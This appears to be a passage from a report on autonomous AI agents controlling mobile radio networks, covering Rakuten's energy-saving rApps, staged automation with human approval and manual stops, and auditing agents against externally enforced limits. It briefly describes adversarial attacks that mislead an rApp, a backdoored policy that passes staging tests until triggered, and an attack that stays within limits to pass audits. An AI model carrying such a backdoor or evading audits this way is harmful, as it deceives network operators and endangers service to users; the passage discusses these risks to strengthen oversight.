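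In RCR Wireless News' *The Agentic Network* (2026), Rakuten Mobile's chief data and AI officer, Sachin Verma, describes rApps that switch radio equipment on and off across Japan without human action and cut power bills by 17% to 20%. He says the company is still working on automatic repairs across the wider network. Gajjar and colleagues caused an energy-saving rApp to make the wrong decision in up to 69% of attempts, so such applications need strict limits.

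Rakuten Symphony, Rakuten's software company, recommends automating in stages. People first approve each action, then the system acts alone within a small scope and at a limited rate, and finally it acts widely with strict rollback conditions, an audit trail and a manual stop. The suggested criteria for moving to the next stage are accuracy, tolerance of drift and incident rate. A backdoored policy could meet all three because it performs well until its trigger appears, so an operator should add the results of attack tests to the criteria.

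Network operators have adopted automation unevenly. In Heavy Reading's *2025 5G AIOps Network Operator Survey* (2025), which two automation software vendors supported, 47% of respondents said their network monitoring ran autonomously for specific tasks. Yet 64% were unlikely to deploy closed-loop automation or expected to do so only in two to three years.

Pearce (2026), in *Autonomous networks are one thing*, asks how much autonomy operators can safely give an agent if they cannot prove that it stayed within its limits. Limits enforced outside the agent make this easier to prove. If the base station records every command it rejects and every setting it applies, an auditor can check compliance without explaining the neural network's decisions. An attack that reduces a slice's resources to the permitted minimum would still pass this audit, because it stays within the limits.
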